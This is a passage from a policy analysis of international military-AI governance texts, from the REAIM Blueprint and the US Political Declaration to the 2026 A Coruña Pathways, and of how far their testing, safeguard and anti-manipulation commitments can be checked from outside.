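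In November 2024 the Chinese and American leaders agreed in Lima that humans rather than AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so the principle itself was evidently not the whole problem. Paragraph 5 is broader because it also covers actions "critical to informing" a decision, which could extend to early-warning and intelligence software. A government might accept the narrower principle but not this one.

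The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives two other explanations. It reports a suspicion that China wanted a free hand to catch up with the United States in military AI, and it points to China's preference for working through the United Nations. Later events give the second explanation some support. The Netherlands and South Korea took the Blueprint's ideas to the UN General Assembly in a resolution that left out weapons of mass destruction. Bruun and colleagues record 159 votes in favour, two against and five abstentions, and China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. But the resolution changed both the forum and the nuclear language, so it is impossible to tell from the vote which had mattered more. None of these explanations concerns testing or safeguards.

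### "Skin in the game"

In *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore welcomed the Blueprint as a step beyond the Call but argued that it would achieve little unless countries committed resources. The Blueprint came with no guidance on implementation and no institution to organise the work. Harjani proposed working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts, and a larger role for the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Netherlands set up after the first summit. States that had endorsed the Blueprint could help to pay for it. He also suggested continuing the regional consultations held in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago before the summit.

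Harjani was right about the missing resources, and Just Security likewise found the Blueprint "light on how to operationalize" its actions. Experts quoted by The Japan Times said nothing guaranteed that its supporters would adhere to it. But the Declaration already had working groups, and although a leading military power ran the technical one, they left almost no public record. REAIM working groups would therefore have needed a requirement to publish as well as funding.

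More funding would not have fixed the Blueprint's content either. Harjani named human control of nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance as its three most promising parts, and did not include the safeguard clause. A well-funded programme to carry out paragraph 9(d) as written could work for years on reducing bias and software faults without ever having anyone attack the system to test it.

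### Was a softer text the price of wider support?

Defenders of the Blueprint thought a stronger text would have had fewer supporters. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) called it "an incremental step forward". He warned Lee that if the process went "too fast, too soon", many countries might well refuse to take part. Brekelmans accepted that "we will never have the whole world on board".

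Later events give this argument some support. The REAIM text of February 2026 was more concrete, and 40 states had endorsed it by the end of that month, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. But by then American policy had changed completely and relations between the United States and Europe had soured, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in endorsements was due to the wording.

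The 2024 totals are less favourable to the defenders of the softer text. The Blueprint had 61 supporters, or 63 on the later count, while the Declaration ended the year with 58, despite its firmer verbs and an American label that put some governments off. The Blueprint therefore had at most five more supporters than the Declaration. It gained support much faster, though, and from every continent, whereas the Declaration had almost none from Latin America. In Southeast Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had joined the Blueprint by January 2025.

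The need for wide support can explain why the states "acknowledge" safeguards and merely discuss testing, but it explains much less well why the text omits deliberate interference by an enemy. A government willing to acknowledge the need for safeguards against malfunctions would have taken on no extra burden by acknowledging interference in the same sentence. The objections that reached the press were about nuclear weapons, great-power rivalry and the choice of forum. Unless some state objected in private, the drafters could probably have added interference to paragraph 9(d) without losing any supporters. At the end of December 2024, no government had yet offered to host a third summit where they might add it.

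## 2025 and 2026: American withdrawal and the A Coruña text

Bruun and colleagues record that Spain eventually agreed to host the third REAIM summit, but that the date moved from September 2025 to February 2026. By the time delegates met in A Coruña, the United States had let the Declaration's process lapse and had voted against a UN resolution on military AI much like one it had supported a year earlier.

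### The end of the Declaration's meetings

The Declaration has had only one plenary, in March 2024. Just Security reported in February 2026 that the process had "stopped" with the change of US administration in 2025. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* used softer wording in July, stating that the United States had "suspended its efforts" despite considerable support among like-minded states.

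Neither article reports that the United States formally withdrew its endorsement, which it could have done with a public announcement. On this evidence, the United States stopped the meetings without renouncing the text. An allied official can therefore still quote measure J to an American counterpart, though doing so may have little influence.

Stopping the meetings is harder to reconcile with the text, because the endorsing states had declared that they "will" continue to discuss the subject. That commitment also applied to the other 57 states, and they could have continued without the United States, since Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain had helped to lead working groups. But Just Security describes the process as having stopped, and suggests that REAIM could fill the gap on practical questions. The other governments probably saw little point in refining an American document that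 the American government no longer promoted.

### The vote against talks at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States voted for the first UN resolution on military AI, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. The two countries proposed a second version in 2025. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it on 6 November, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, with 167 votes in favour, five against and five abstentions. Bruun and colleagues name the five opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

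The main new element was a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026 for "informal exchanges", so a state that voted in favour was agreeing to discussions. The Dutch representative described a gradual approach and told the committee that the sponsors "do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript.

In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States argued that the resolution risked starting down a path to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI and over American forces. It called any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty that would stifle innovation. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) connected the vote with President Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance in artificial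 intelligence".

The delegation still welcomed talks with other nations outside the UN and called the United States the "gold standard" for the military use of AI. As evidence, it pointed out that the US military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. The State Department had drawn much of the Declaration from those two documents. The delegation did not mention the Declaration, even though it was the obvious example of American engagement outside the UN.

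Russia's objections had more to do with robustness. Its representative complained that the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach", in which responsible use must be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy, and called these criteria controversial and unknown to international humanitarian law. Russia would not accept even "reliable" as a shared standard, though it is about the mildest word for a system that works as intended.

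### "Any lawful use"

US domestic policy changed in the same direction. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, released a new AI strategy. Just Security reports that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and allows "any lawful use" of military AI.

The "any lawful use" standard has some force, because the law of armed conflict obliges commanders to do what is feasible to verify their targets. An officer who relied on a targeting system that he knew the enemy could easily fool might well break the law. But the standard is a rule about what AI may do, and most of what measures H, I and J cover is good practice rather than legal duty. For example, buying fuel-planning software that an enemy can corrupt doesn't break the law of armed conflict, but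 the Declaration asked states to have safeguards for that software too.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which includes rules on spoofing and adaptive adversaries, is a separate document with an uncertain future. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites a Washington Post report that Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update its policy within 90 days. The new version had not appeared by late September. It could keep the testing rules while loosening those on human judgement, since a military that wants to move fast still wants weapons that work under jamming. The United States would then continue to test its weapons under adversarial conditions while no longer promoting any international text on the subject.

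### The Global Commission's report

While the United States was pulling back, the REAIM process produced its longest piece of guidance. The Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), the expert body that the Netherlands had launched at the first summit, published *Responsible by Design* (2025) in September. South Korea launched the report at a UN Security Council debate. Outside experts and organisations had commented on the commissioners' draft that February and March in a "Red Teaming Exercise".

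RSIS summarises the report as three guiding principles and five core recommendations. Testing appears among the principles, one of which calls for systematic and structured design, development and testing over a system's whole life. The core recommendations are about other things:

- anchoring military AI in ethical principles and international law;
- national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life;
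- a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons;
- a permanent forum for dialogue;
- a central network of experts to help states build their capacity.

None of the five is specifically about enemy interference, detecting failures or switching systems off. The second comes nearest, since an official who must answer for a system's failures has a reason to test it properly. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (Ermert, 2026), an article on the A Coruña summit for the German technology site heise, the commission also favoured risk assessments before deployment and databases of systems' possible risks and side effects. Ermert was struck by the commission report's long list of AI systems already in military use, including NATO's Maven Smart and a Chinese chatbot built on an American open model, which showed how far diplomacy had fallen behind.

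In the Pathways, the endorsing states "take note" of the report. RSIS finds that the states took up the report's three principles in general terms but only the first two of its core recommendations. RSIS matches those two recommendations with eight paragraphs of the Pathways, including the one on testing but neither of the two that mention manipulation by an adversary. The most useful new language in the Pathways therefore seems to have come from somewhere other than the commission's core recommendations.

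### The opponent appears in the text

In paragraph 11 of the 28-paragraph Pathways, the endorsing states call it "critical to consider" risks such as "cyber threats and adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs". None of the three earlier texts is as direct. Officials reading the Declaration had to infer from words like "security" and "effectiveness" that a test should include an enemy.

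In this phrase, manipulating data includes planting mislabelled photographs in a training set. It arguably also includes deceptive inputs, because a patterned panel on a missile launcher changes the data that reach the drone's model. Manipulating a model could mean altering its stored weights, and manipulating outputs could mean changing what appears on an analyst's screen. The list omits sensors and radio links. Sending a false satellite signal probably counts as manipulating data, but jamming a command link does not fit any of the three terms well, and it falls under "cyber threats" only if electronic warfare counts as cyber.

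The states also warn in paragraph 11 that advances in AI may outpace the methods for assuring it, and mention artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as possible cases. The warning may be sound, but defence ministries already have trouble assuring much simpler systems, such as image-recognition software that snow or a printed patch can confuse.

Paragraph 17 covers only data and is more practical. It calls for stronger measures to protect the "integrity, availability and confidentiality" of data and to reduce the risk of "poisoning or other manipulation, also by non-state actors" such as terrorists. The word "also" implies that other states are the main suspects. The Call to Action had called for control over the quality of training data without mentioning sabotage, and the Blueprint had dropped the reference to training data. At the summit, an official from Spain's National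 Cryptologic Centre also warned that poisoned data sets could lead to false intelligence, as Ermert reports.

An air force that took paragraph 17 seriously would record who supplied and labelled each training image. It could then have a second contractor relabel a sample and compare the results. This might expose a saboteur who had labelled bombers with a white square on the wing as airliners, but only if the sample included some of those images. If the saboteur had altered only a few hundred images out of a million, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Paragraph 17 doesn't specify how much stronger protection should be, so both a thorough check and a token one would satisfy it.

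### Risk assessments and testing

Paragraph 14 addresses how threats change after a system enters service, which the Declaration had covered only in general terms. The states are to consider assessing risks before deployment and to update the assessments as "systems, operational environments and threat landscapes evolve". For example, an enemy might start using a jammer that works on the frequency of an army's reconnaissance drones months after the army bought them. Measure I calls for testing throughout a system's life, but only within its defined uses, which the jammer does not change. Under paragraph 14, the new jammer is itself a reason to reassess the drones' risks.

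The army would only be reviewing a document, though. The paragraph does not call for new trials when the threat changes, or say what should happen if the updated assessment is bad. The Pentagon's directive is firmer on this point, since new enemy countermeasures can trigger another review of an approved weapon by senior officials.

Paragraph 15, on testing, contains two good ideas. The first is to write testing requirements into procurement, which gives a ministry leverage because a contractor must pass the tests in its contract to be paid. The second is to associate systems with the "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". A commander who wanted to use daylight boat-spotting software at night could then check whether it had been tested for that use.

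The paragraph recommends certification against requirements "proportionate to intended benefits and risks", and including benefits could cause trouble. Steene and Jenks had explained the Declaration's "appropriate" only in terms of the consequences of failure. If benefits also count, a ministry could argue for an easier test for a drone its troops badly need. Sometimes that would be right, since troops without any drones also die, but an enemy will work hardest to defeat the systems that soldiers most want in a war.

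Paragraph 15, on testing, also does not mention adversaries. The best interpretation of paragraphs 11 and 15 together is that the tests should include adversarial manipulation, but a test manager who is given only paragraph 15 could miss this.

### Records and research

In paragraph 18 the states call for audit trails and documentation throughout a system's life, including "mechanisms for incident reporting and lessons learned". These records matter more when there is an enemy, because an attack and an accident can look identical at first. If a drone labels a launcher as a lorry, the stored images may show whether fog or a patterned panel caused the error. Paragraph 20 adds that states should consider digital forensics and clear procedures for reviews and investigations afterwards. Neither paragraph specifies who should receive the reports. Ermert writes that some participants in A Coruña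 hoped for an international database of military AI incidents, but the Pathways does not contain one.

Paragraph 25 concerns research to make AI secure and reliable, including work on "interpretability and robustness". Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers. "Robustness" here has its engineering meaning, which it did not have in the November text or the Blueprint. But the states treat robustness as a subject for research with industry and universities, and they do not ask anywhere in the Pathways that systems in service be robust.

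### No word on switching off

The Pathways has no clause on deactivating or disengaging a system. The nearest term is "decommissioning", in paragraph 9, which means retiring equipment at the end of its life. The text also has no clause on detecting failures, apart from the word "monitoring" in the same list of life-cycle stages. It does not use the word "safeguard", which appears in all three earlier texts.

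Some of the loss is indirect. The Pathways omits the Blueprint's reference to human "control over the use of force", which had at least implied an ability to call off an attack. Paragraph 12 comes closest, stating that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", but a commander can ignore a system's advice much more easily than recall a munition in flight.

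A government could follow every paragraph of the Pathways and still field weapons that nobody can stop. This gap matters more as humans play a smaller part in using weapons. Jeroen van der Vlugt, the chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, told the summit that the rule requiring a human to trigger every weapon was outdated and no longer held even for some conventional weapons. He wanted clear responsibility along the whole chain of command instead. If he is right that nobody will approve each shot, the ability to stop a system that has started to go wrong becomes one of the main forms of control left.

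Many of the endorsing states have a commitment on deactivation in other texts. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 endorsing states, 24 of which belong to NATO, whose 2021 strategy calls for both detection and the ability to disengage. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore had accepted the Declaration's measure J, which mentions both, though only as examples. Pakistan and Chile endorsed the Pathways but were not on the Declaration's November 2023 list.

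No published account of the summit explains the omission. The drafters may have thought that the Blueprint had dealt with safeguards, since the Pathways builds on it. They may also have faced the same difficulty as the negotiators of the November text, who had to allow for systems with no useful off switch. But NATO's wording had solved that difficulty, and most of the governments that endorsed the Pathways had already agreed to that wording.

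### From "consider" to "conduct"

The whole operative part of the Pathways is formally an invitation. In paragraph 7, the states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable", including companies and universities, to take the steps that follow. The Pathways has no equivalent of the Declaration's passage in which endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures. The verbs within the invitation vary widely.

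| Paragraph | Verb | Subject | Least a government could do to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "consider" | Adversarial manipulation | Discuss it |
| 14 | "consider" | Risk assessments | Decide whether to carry one out |
| 15 | "promote", "integrate" | Testing | Add a testing clause to its standard contracts |
| 16 | "conduct" | Legal reviews of weapons | Carry out reviews that the law already requires of it |
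| 17 | "strengthen" | Protection of data | Add one precaution to those it has |
| 18 | "maintain" | Audit trails and documentation | Keep records, including of incidents |
| 25 | "participate in and support" | Research on robustness | Join one research programme |

The Pathways uses its firmest verb for legal reviews, where it calls for nothing new, and its weakest for adversarial manipulation, the most important addition in the document. Paragraphs 17 and 18 are the strongest on robustness, because "strengthen" and "maintain" call for action that a ministry would have to organise and pay for. As written, the Pathways therefore gives a better account than the Declaration of how military AI fails, but calls for less action in response.

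### From 35 states to 45

On 5 February, the day the Pathways came out, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed it, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40. HCSS (2026), the Dutch research centre that serves as the Global Commission's secretariat, put the total at "more than 40" in the same month. Spain's undated list has 45 names. This final figure is about half of the states attending, compared with about 70% in The Hague and two thirds in Seoul.

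The A Coruña text is the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China has endorsed. Both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul, according to Horowitz and Kahn. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on Spain's list of endorsers. The list also includes Ukraine, whose army has daily experience of jamming. Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, are not on the list.

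Several delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made governments hesitant to sign joint texts. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that states unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to endorse principles that a great power might oppose. RSIS adds that the dispute over a possible American annexation of Greenland had intensified weeks before the summit, and that the process had lost momentum because of the long postponement.

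Yasmin Afina gives a different explanation, that some governments disliked endorsing more concrete policies. The two explanations are difficult to separate, but the UN vote of December 2025 offers a partial test. Bruun and colleagues list 50 main co-sponsors of resolution 80/58, and 12 of these are missing from Spain's list, including Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Brazil. Two months before A Coruña, fear of annoying Washington had not stopped these 12 from co-sponsoring a text that the United States openly opposed.

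Apart from the Greenland dispute, the difference by February was in what these governments were being asked to support. The resolution offered three days of talks, whereas the Pathways lists tasks for their own defence ministries. That favours Afina's explanation, though some of the 12 may not have attended the summit. The ten late endorsements suggest that other governments had no deep objection and only needed time. None of these accounts identifies a paragraph that any government refused to accept.

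Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. This description fits a limit on autonomous attack reasonably well, but it fits the paragraphs on manipulation and poisoning badly. An army that protects its training data becomes harder to beat whether or not its rivals do the same, so those paragraphs should have been among the easiest to endorse.

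RSIS rejects another explanation, that the new UN track had drawn support away from REAIM, on the grounds that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both. This does not fully rule out the explanation, since a government may still prefer to work through the forum that includes everyone.

The new administration's general hostility to international norms, which Just Security describes, is a simpler explanation for the American refusal than fear of binding rules. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes a Beijing Daily reporter who suggested that Washington feared such rules would slow its forces and erode its technological lead. But the Pathways is not binding, and the previous administration had endorsed two similar documents without slowing its forces.

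Observers had mainly blamed China's refusal in Seoul in 2024 on the paragraph about human control of nuclear weapons. The Pathways contains no such paragraph. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states would not have accepted one, and a UN General Assembly vote on the issue in December 2025 supports this view, since the United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine states that voted against. China still stayed away from the Pathways, so the nuclear language cannot have been its only objection. Its preference for working through the UN looks more important than it did in 2024.

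### Geneva, June 2026

The meeting that the United States had voted against took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without an American delegation. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus on any option, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures, but they largely agreed that further talks would be useful.

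American forces had used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Many participants warned that such tools leave less time for human judgement and make "AI errors and malfunctions" more likely. Klare's account does not mention manipulation by an enemy, which the states in A Coruña had called critical four months earlier.

Participants also discussed what kind of talks should follow. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, and that many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious form. Some wanted it to focus on particular topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, which could include robustness. China supported a new process. Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus, so any state can block a result. The United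 States had already prevented that body from meeting formally in 2026 by opposing an agenda item on emerging technologies.

### Autumn 2026

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted the third Dutch and Korean resolution, with 171 states in favour. According to Nguyen's article for the South Korean government's website, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. First Committee resolutions then go to the full Assembly, which took less than a month to adopt the previous one.

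In June, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a centre on AI, peace and security. In October it announced a forum on military AI and voluntary guidelines for the companies that supply it. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is "ultimately reliable, predictable" and able to comply with the law. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, helped to fund the centre. The United States did so while rejecting UN control over military AI.

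The separate talks on autonomous weapons were less encouraging. Yu, again relaying the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the draft during the last 15 hours of negotiations in September. They deleted wording that called for AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, along with a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets before an attack. The account rests on anonymous sources, and neither government responded to the newspaper's questions. But it fits Russia's complaint about the word "reliable" in New York the year before. It also shows how far American policy had moved from the Declaration, which asked every endorsing state to ensure the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of its systems.

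The talks ended in November with an agreement to develop regulations for autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia had weakened the agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that states left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Even a strong text would apply only to weapons, so the Declaration and the REAIM documents would still have to cover reconnaissance drones and planning software.

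REAIM will continue. In February RSIS had found no sign of a fourth summit, but Kenya announced at the June meeting in Geneva that it would host one in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security observes that the United States has not rejected REAIM as it has rejected a UN role, so an American return is possible. RSIS had advised that any future summit should perhaps move away from outcome documents and focus on putting guardrails into practice. If Kenya takes that advice, the summit may get more done, but there will be no outcome document in which to add the missing clause on switching systems off.

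## What an outside observer could check

Allies, rivals, parliaments and journalists all have reasons to ask whether a government has kept its commitments on military AI, but their access differs. An ally may read a test report under a secrecy agreement, while most outsiders, including journalists, have to work from published documents and visible events.

For an outside observer, a commitment is checkable from public acts if a state can keep it only by doing something in public, so that silence means non-compliance. It is partly checkable if the state could comply in private, or if outsiders can see some of the evidence but cannot tell how complete it is. It is not checkable if the evidence stays with the ministry and its contractors. The table applies these definitions to the main commitments in REAIM's Call to Action, the November text of the U.S. State Department's Political Declaration,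 the Blueprint in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), and REAIM's 2026 Pathways. Numbers and letters in brackets identify the paragraphs and measures.

| Text | Checkable from public acts | Partly checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | Continuing the global dialogue (17) | National strategies (19); exchange of good practices (14, 18) | Sufficient testing before adoption (8); safeguards and human oversight (12) |
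| November text | Making the endorsement public | Releasing "appropriate information"; continued discussions; legal reviews (B) | Auditable methods (F); defined uses (H); testing (I); safeguards (J) |
| Blueprint | Continuing the global dialogue (20) | National strategies and laws (8); talks on testing (10); exchange of lessons (11) | Safeguards against malfunctions (9(d)) |
| Pathways | None | Testing requirements in procurement (15); a national focal point (21); information sharing and visits (23) | Risk assessments (14); protection of data (17); audit trails and incident reporting (18) |

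An outside observer could check almost none of the commitments on robustness. The main exception is the Pathways' paragraph on procurement, because ministries publish some of their tenders. An observer might find a clause in a tender that requires tests under jamming, but would rarely find the test plan and almost never the result.

An outside observer can only partly check national strategies, because the REAIM texts call on states to develop them but do not call for their publication. Publication confirms that a strategy exists, but a government that has published none may still have a secret one. Endorsement is much easier to check. For example, *Dr Ng* (2024), a notice from Singapore's Ministry of Defence dated the last day of the Seoul summit, records that Singapore endorsed the Blueprint.

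### The six undertakings

The November text lists six things that endorsing states "will" do. These are the Declaration's strongest commitments, so they are the fairest to test.

| Undertaking | What outsiders could see by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Implement the measures | Some national policies, and very little about particular systems |
| Make the commitment public and release "appropriate information" on implementation | The endorsements, and a few policy documents |
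| Support "other appropriate efforts" towards responsible and lawful use | Votes at the United Nations and endorsements of the REAIM texts |
| Continue discussions among endorsing states | One plenary, in March 2024 |
| Promote implementation, and refine or add measures | No revised text |
| Engage other states and promote the measures in other forums | A mention of the Declaration in the Blueprint, and none in the Pathways |

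The word "appropriate" qualifies three of the six, which makes even public evidence hard to use. The United States' 2025 vote against the UN resolution on military AI is on public record, but an American official could say that the resolution was not an "appropriate" effort, and the Declaration does not define the word.

The commitment to continue discussions has no such qualifier, and the planned second plenary never took place. Governments may have kept talking in private, but this is the clearest case where an outsider could see that the endorsing states had probably stopped keeping a commitment.

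Endorsing states promise to announce their endorsement and to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". A ministry could claim to have kept the second promise with a one-page statement that it has trained its staff and reviewed its safeguards. Nobody collects these releases. An observer who finds nothing on a ministry's website cannot tell whether officials decided that nothing was suitable for release or never considered the question. Steene and Jenks comment on all ten measures individually but do not interpret this clause.

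The word "appropriate" limits what a state releases, but the clause still commits the state to releasing something, since "will release" would otherwise have no meaning. A member of parliament could therefore ask a defence minister what the government has released since it endorsed the Declaration. An answer of "nothing" would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

### Who may audit

Two other changes in November 2023 reduced what outsiders could expect to see. The February text, as reprinted by Inside Unmanned Systems, called for military AI to have "auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures, and documentation". It did not specify an auditor, which could have been the ministry itself, a national audit office, a parliamentary committee or an ally. Measure F of the November text instead called for the same items to be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense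 personnel".

Steene and Jenks confirm that the narrowing was deliberate. They write that measure F "is not intended to suggest or require" that people outside a state's defence establishment be able to carry out such an audit. Measure F therefore gives neither a civilian safety regulator nor an allied government a claim to see the records.

The change took away less than it may seem to, since a state could already have read "auditable" in the February text as auditable by its own staff. Contractors often treat their training data and design methods as trade secrets, and a ministry that accepts this cannot find out whether anyone has tampered with the data. Even in its narrower form, Measure F gives the ministry's officials a reason to insist on access. Any outside check would also require internal records to exist.

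The other change was that the November text dropped the commitment to publish principles. In February, states were to "adopt, publish, and implement principles" for their armed forces' use of AI. Under measure A of the November text, they should ensure that their military organisations "adopt and implement these principles". That commitment may have been dropped simply because "these principles" are the Declaration's own, which are already public. But the February version would have required each government to issue its own document. A journalist could have compared the Italian document with the Canadian one, or this year's with last year's, and asked why a sentence on testing had disappeared. After November, the only remaining commitment to publish anything beyond the endorsement was the one on "appropriate information", which is worded more firmly but is much vaguer about what states should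 publish.

### Incident reports and visits in the Pathways

The Pathways has more about sharing information than the earlier texts, but it gives nobody a right to receive any. Under paragraph 18, audit trails and incident reporting are meant to strengthen "traceability, explainability and oversight". A government could serve that purpose by sending incident reports to parliament, or by keeping them in the unit where the incident happened.

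Paragraph 23 covers confidence-building measures between states, which are voluntary and to be taken "as appropriate". "Where consistent with national security", states would share information and, "where feasible", explore opportunities for visits. The information covers national policies, oversight arrangements, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments. The paragraph does not mention test methods or results.

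An outside observer can learn a good deal from a ministry's risk-assessment method. If the template has lines for fog, worn sensors and operator error but none for deliberate interference, officials may not be considering an enemy. However, a line for deliberate interference doesn't show how carefully anyone fills it in.

Visits have similar limits. Paragraph 23 mentions "facilities or centres of excellence", which could include a test range. Visiting engineers could see whether the range has jammers and ask who operates them. But they would see only what the host chose to show them that day, and could not tell whether a drone already in service had ever flown there.

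### What six governments have published

The United States, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Canada led the process, so they were the endorsing states most likely to have released information about safeguards and testing, if any had. Japan was also a likely candidate because it has published the document most closely tied to the Declaration.

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) reprints all ten of the Political Declaration's measures in a table and sets seven technical requirements for new equipment. One requires testers to evaluate a system's reliability, effectiveness and security "from various perspectives", and another requires the system to have mechanisms that reduce the risk of malfunction or serious failure. Officials check these requirements at milestones during development. They can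 also cancel a project at the concept stage if it fails a legal and policy review.

The guideline is narrower than the Declaration in two ways. It covers only research and development, whereas measure I calls for testing throughout a system's life. Its technical review also applies only to "high-risk" systems, which exclude AI whose output does not affect a destructive function, while measures I and J apply to that AI too. Another weakness, identified by The Japan Times, is that ministry officials do the screening themselves and depend on what companies choose to disclose about their AI. Screening by officials is consistent with measure F, which does not call for any other auditor.

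The British rules are the most detailed on enemy interference. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for all defence projects that include AI, "must" marks a compulsory requirement. Project teams must:

- analyse how an adversary could interfere with the AI, including through misleading inputs and poisoned training data;
- demonstrate safe behaviour when the system receives inputs outside the conditions it was designed for;
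- take an operational system out of use, pending review, if it behaves outside acceptable bounds.

This is much firmer than measure J, and anyone can read it. But the cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the additional risk. The public version replaces references to other internal rules with a placeholder, so an outsider cannot trace all the requirements.

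The directive requires the heads of major defence organisations to send a senior official an annual statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. These statements are internal, but the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary in October 2025. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the work of senior officers responsible for AI in 17 defence organisations. It describes implementation as "at a formative stage" and names a shortage of qualified people as the greatest difficulty. It also reports that over half of the organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

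An outsider can learn from the summary that Britain has people and procedures in place, but not whether its systems work under attack. The summary contains no test results, failure rates or incident counts. The ministry states that each organisation's management of ethical risk is "appropriate" to the risks it holds, but gives no evidence a reader could use to dispute this. The senior officers are not testers or certifiers, so even their unpublished statements may contain little about how particular systems performed.

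The United States has published many policy documents, including its ethical principles, its directive on autonomous weapons and the Responsible AI Toolkit. The Pentagon's testing office comes closer to publishing results, in its annual reports on weapons programmes. American law already required these reports decades before the Declaration.

Evidence about the other three governments is thinner. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General asked states for their views on military AI. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) contains replies from 31 member states, including the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, but none from Canada or the United States. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says on its page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that it also posts late replies online, so a government missing from the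 report may have answered later.

The request was about opportunities and challenges for international security, so a reply is not an account of how a state applies the Declaration. States raised risks including data poisoning and poor testing procedures, but a government can name these as weaknesses of AI in general much more easily than it can disclose which of its own systems have them. The replies also do not show what the Dutch, South Korean and Canadian governments may have published elsewhere about their own rules.

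### After endorsement, or because of it?

Some of these documents appeared after the governments endorsed the Declaration, but the timing does not show that endorsement caused them. Better evidence would be a citation of the Declaration, a plan that did not exist before endorsement, or content that follows the Declaration rather than older national policy where the two differ.

The American directive on autonomous weapons and the ethical principles are older than the Declaration, and the Pentagon designed the toolkit to apply those principles. These documents therefore do not show that the Declaration changed American policy.

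Britain can fairly point to its directive and the 2025 summary as "appropriate information", but it would probably have published both without the Declaration or the REAIM summits. It issued the directive a year after endorsing the Declaration and two months after co-hosting the Seoul summit, but the directive implements ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022, before any of the four texts existed. The directive's 13 references include neither the Declaration nor a REAIM document, and its cover note gives NATO as the reason for a common approach among allies. The 2025 summary does not mention the Declaration or REAIM. It attributes its publication to "our transparency commitment", without linking this to the one in the November text.

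The evidence that the Declaration had influence is stronger for Japan. The guideline cites the Declaration as an example of the new international frameworks Japan was responding to. In a summary of the guideline, Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) adds that research and development must be consistent with the Declaration. The appendix works through an example using the American toolkit, which US officials had demonstrated at the 2024 plenary. The Declaration's meetings may have led Japan to use the toolkit, but it was already online and Japanese officials could have found it themselves.

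Other influences also shaped the guideline. RSIS (2025) reports that the ministry had already planned it in its 2024 AI policy and meant to refer to Japan's civilian AI guidelines for business as well. The 2024 policy came after Japan's endorsement, so the timing is consistent with influence from the Declaration. The guideline also relies heavily on Japan's position in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Japan would probably have written some guideline without the Declaration, but it would have looked different.

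### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

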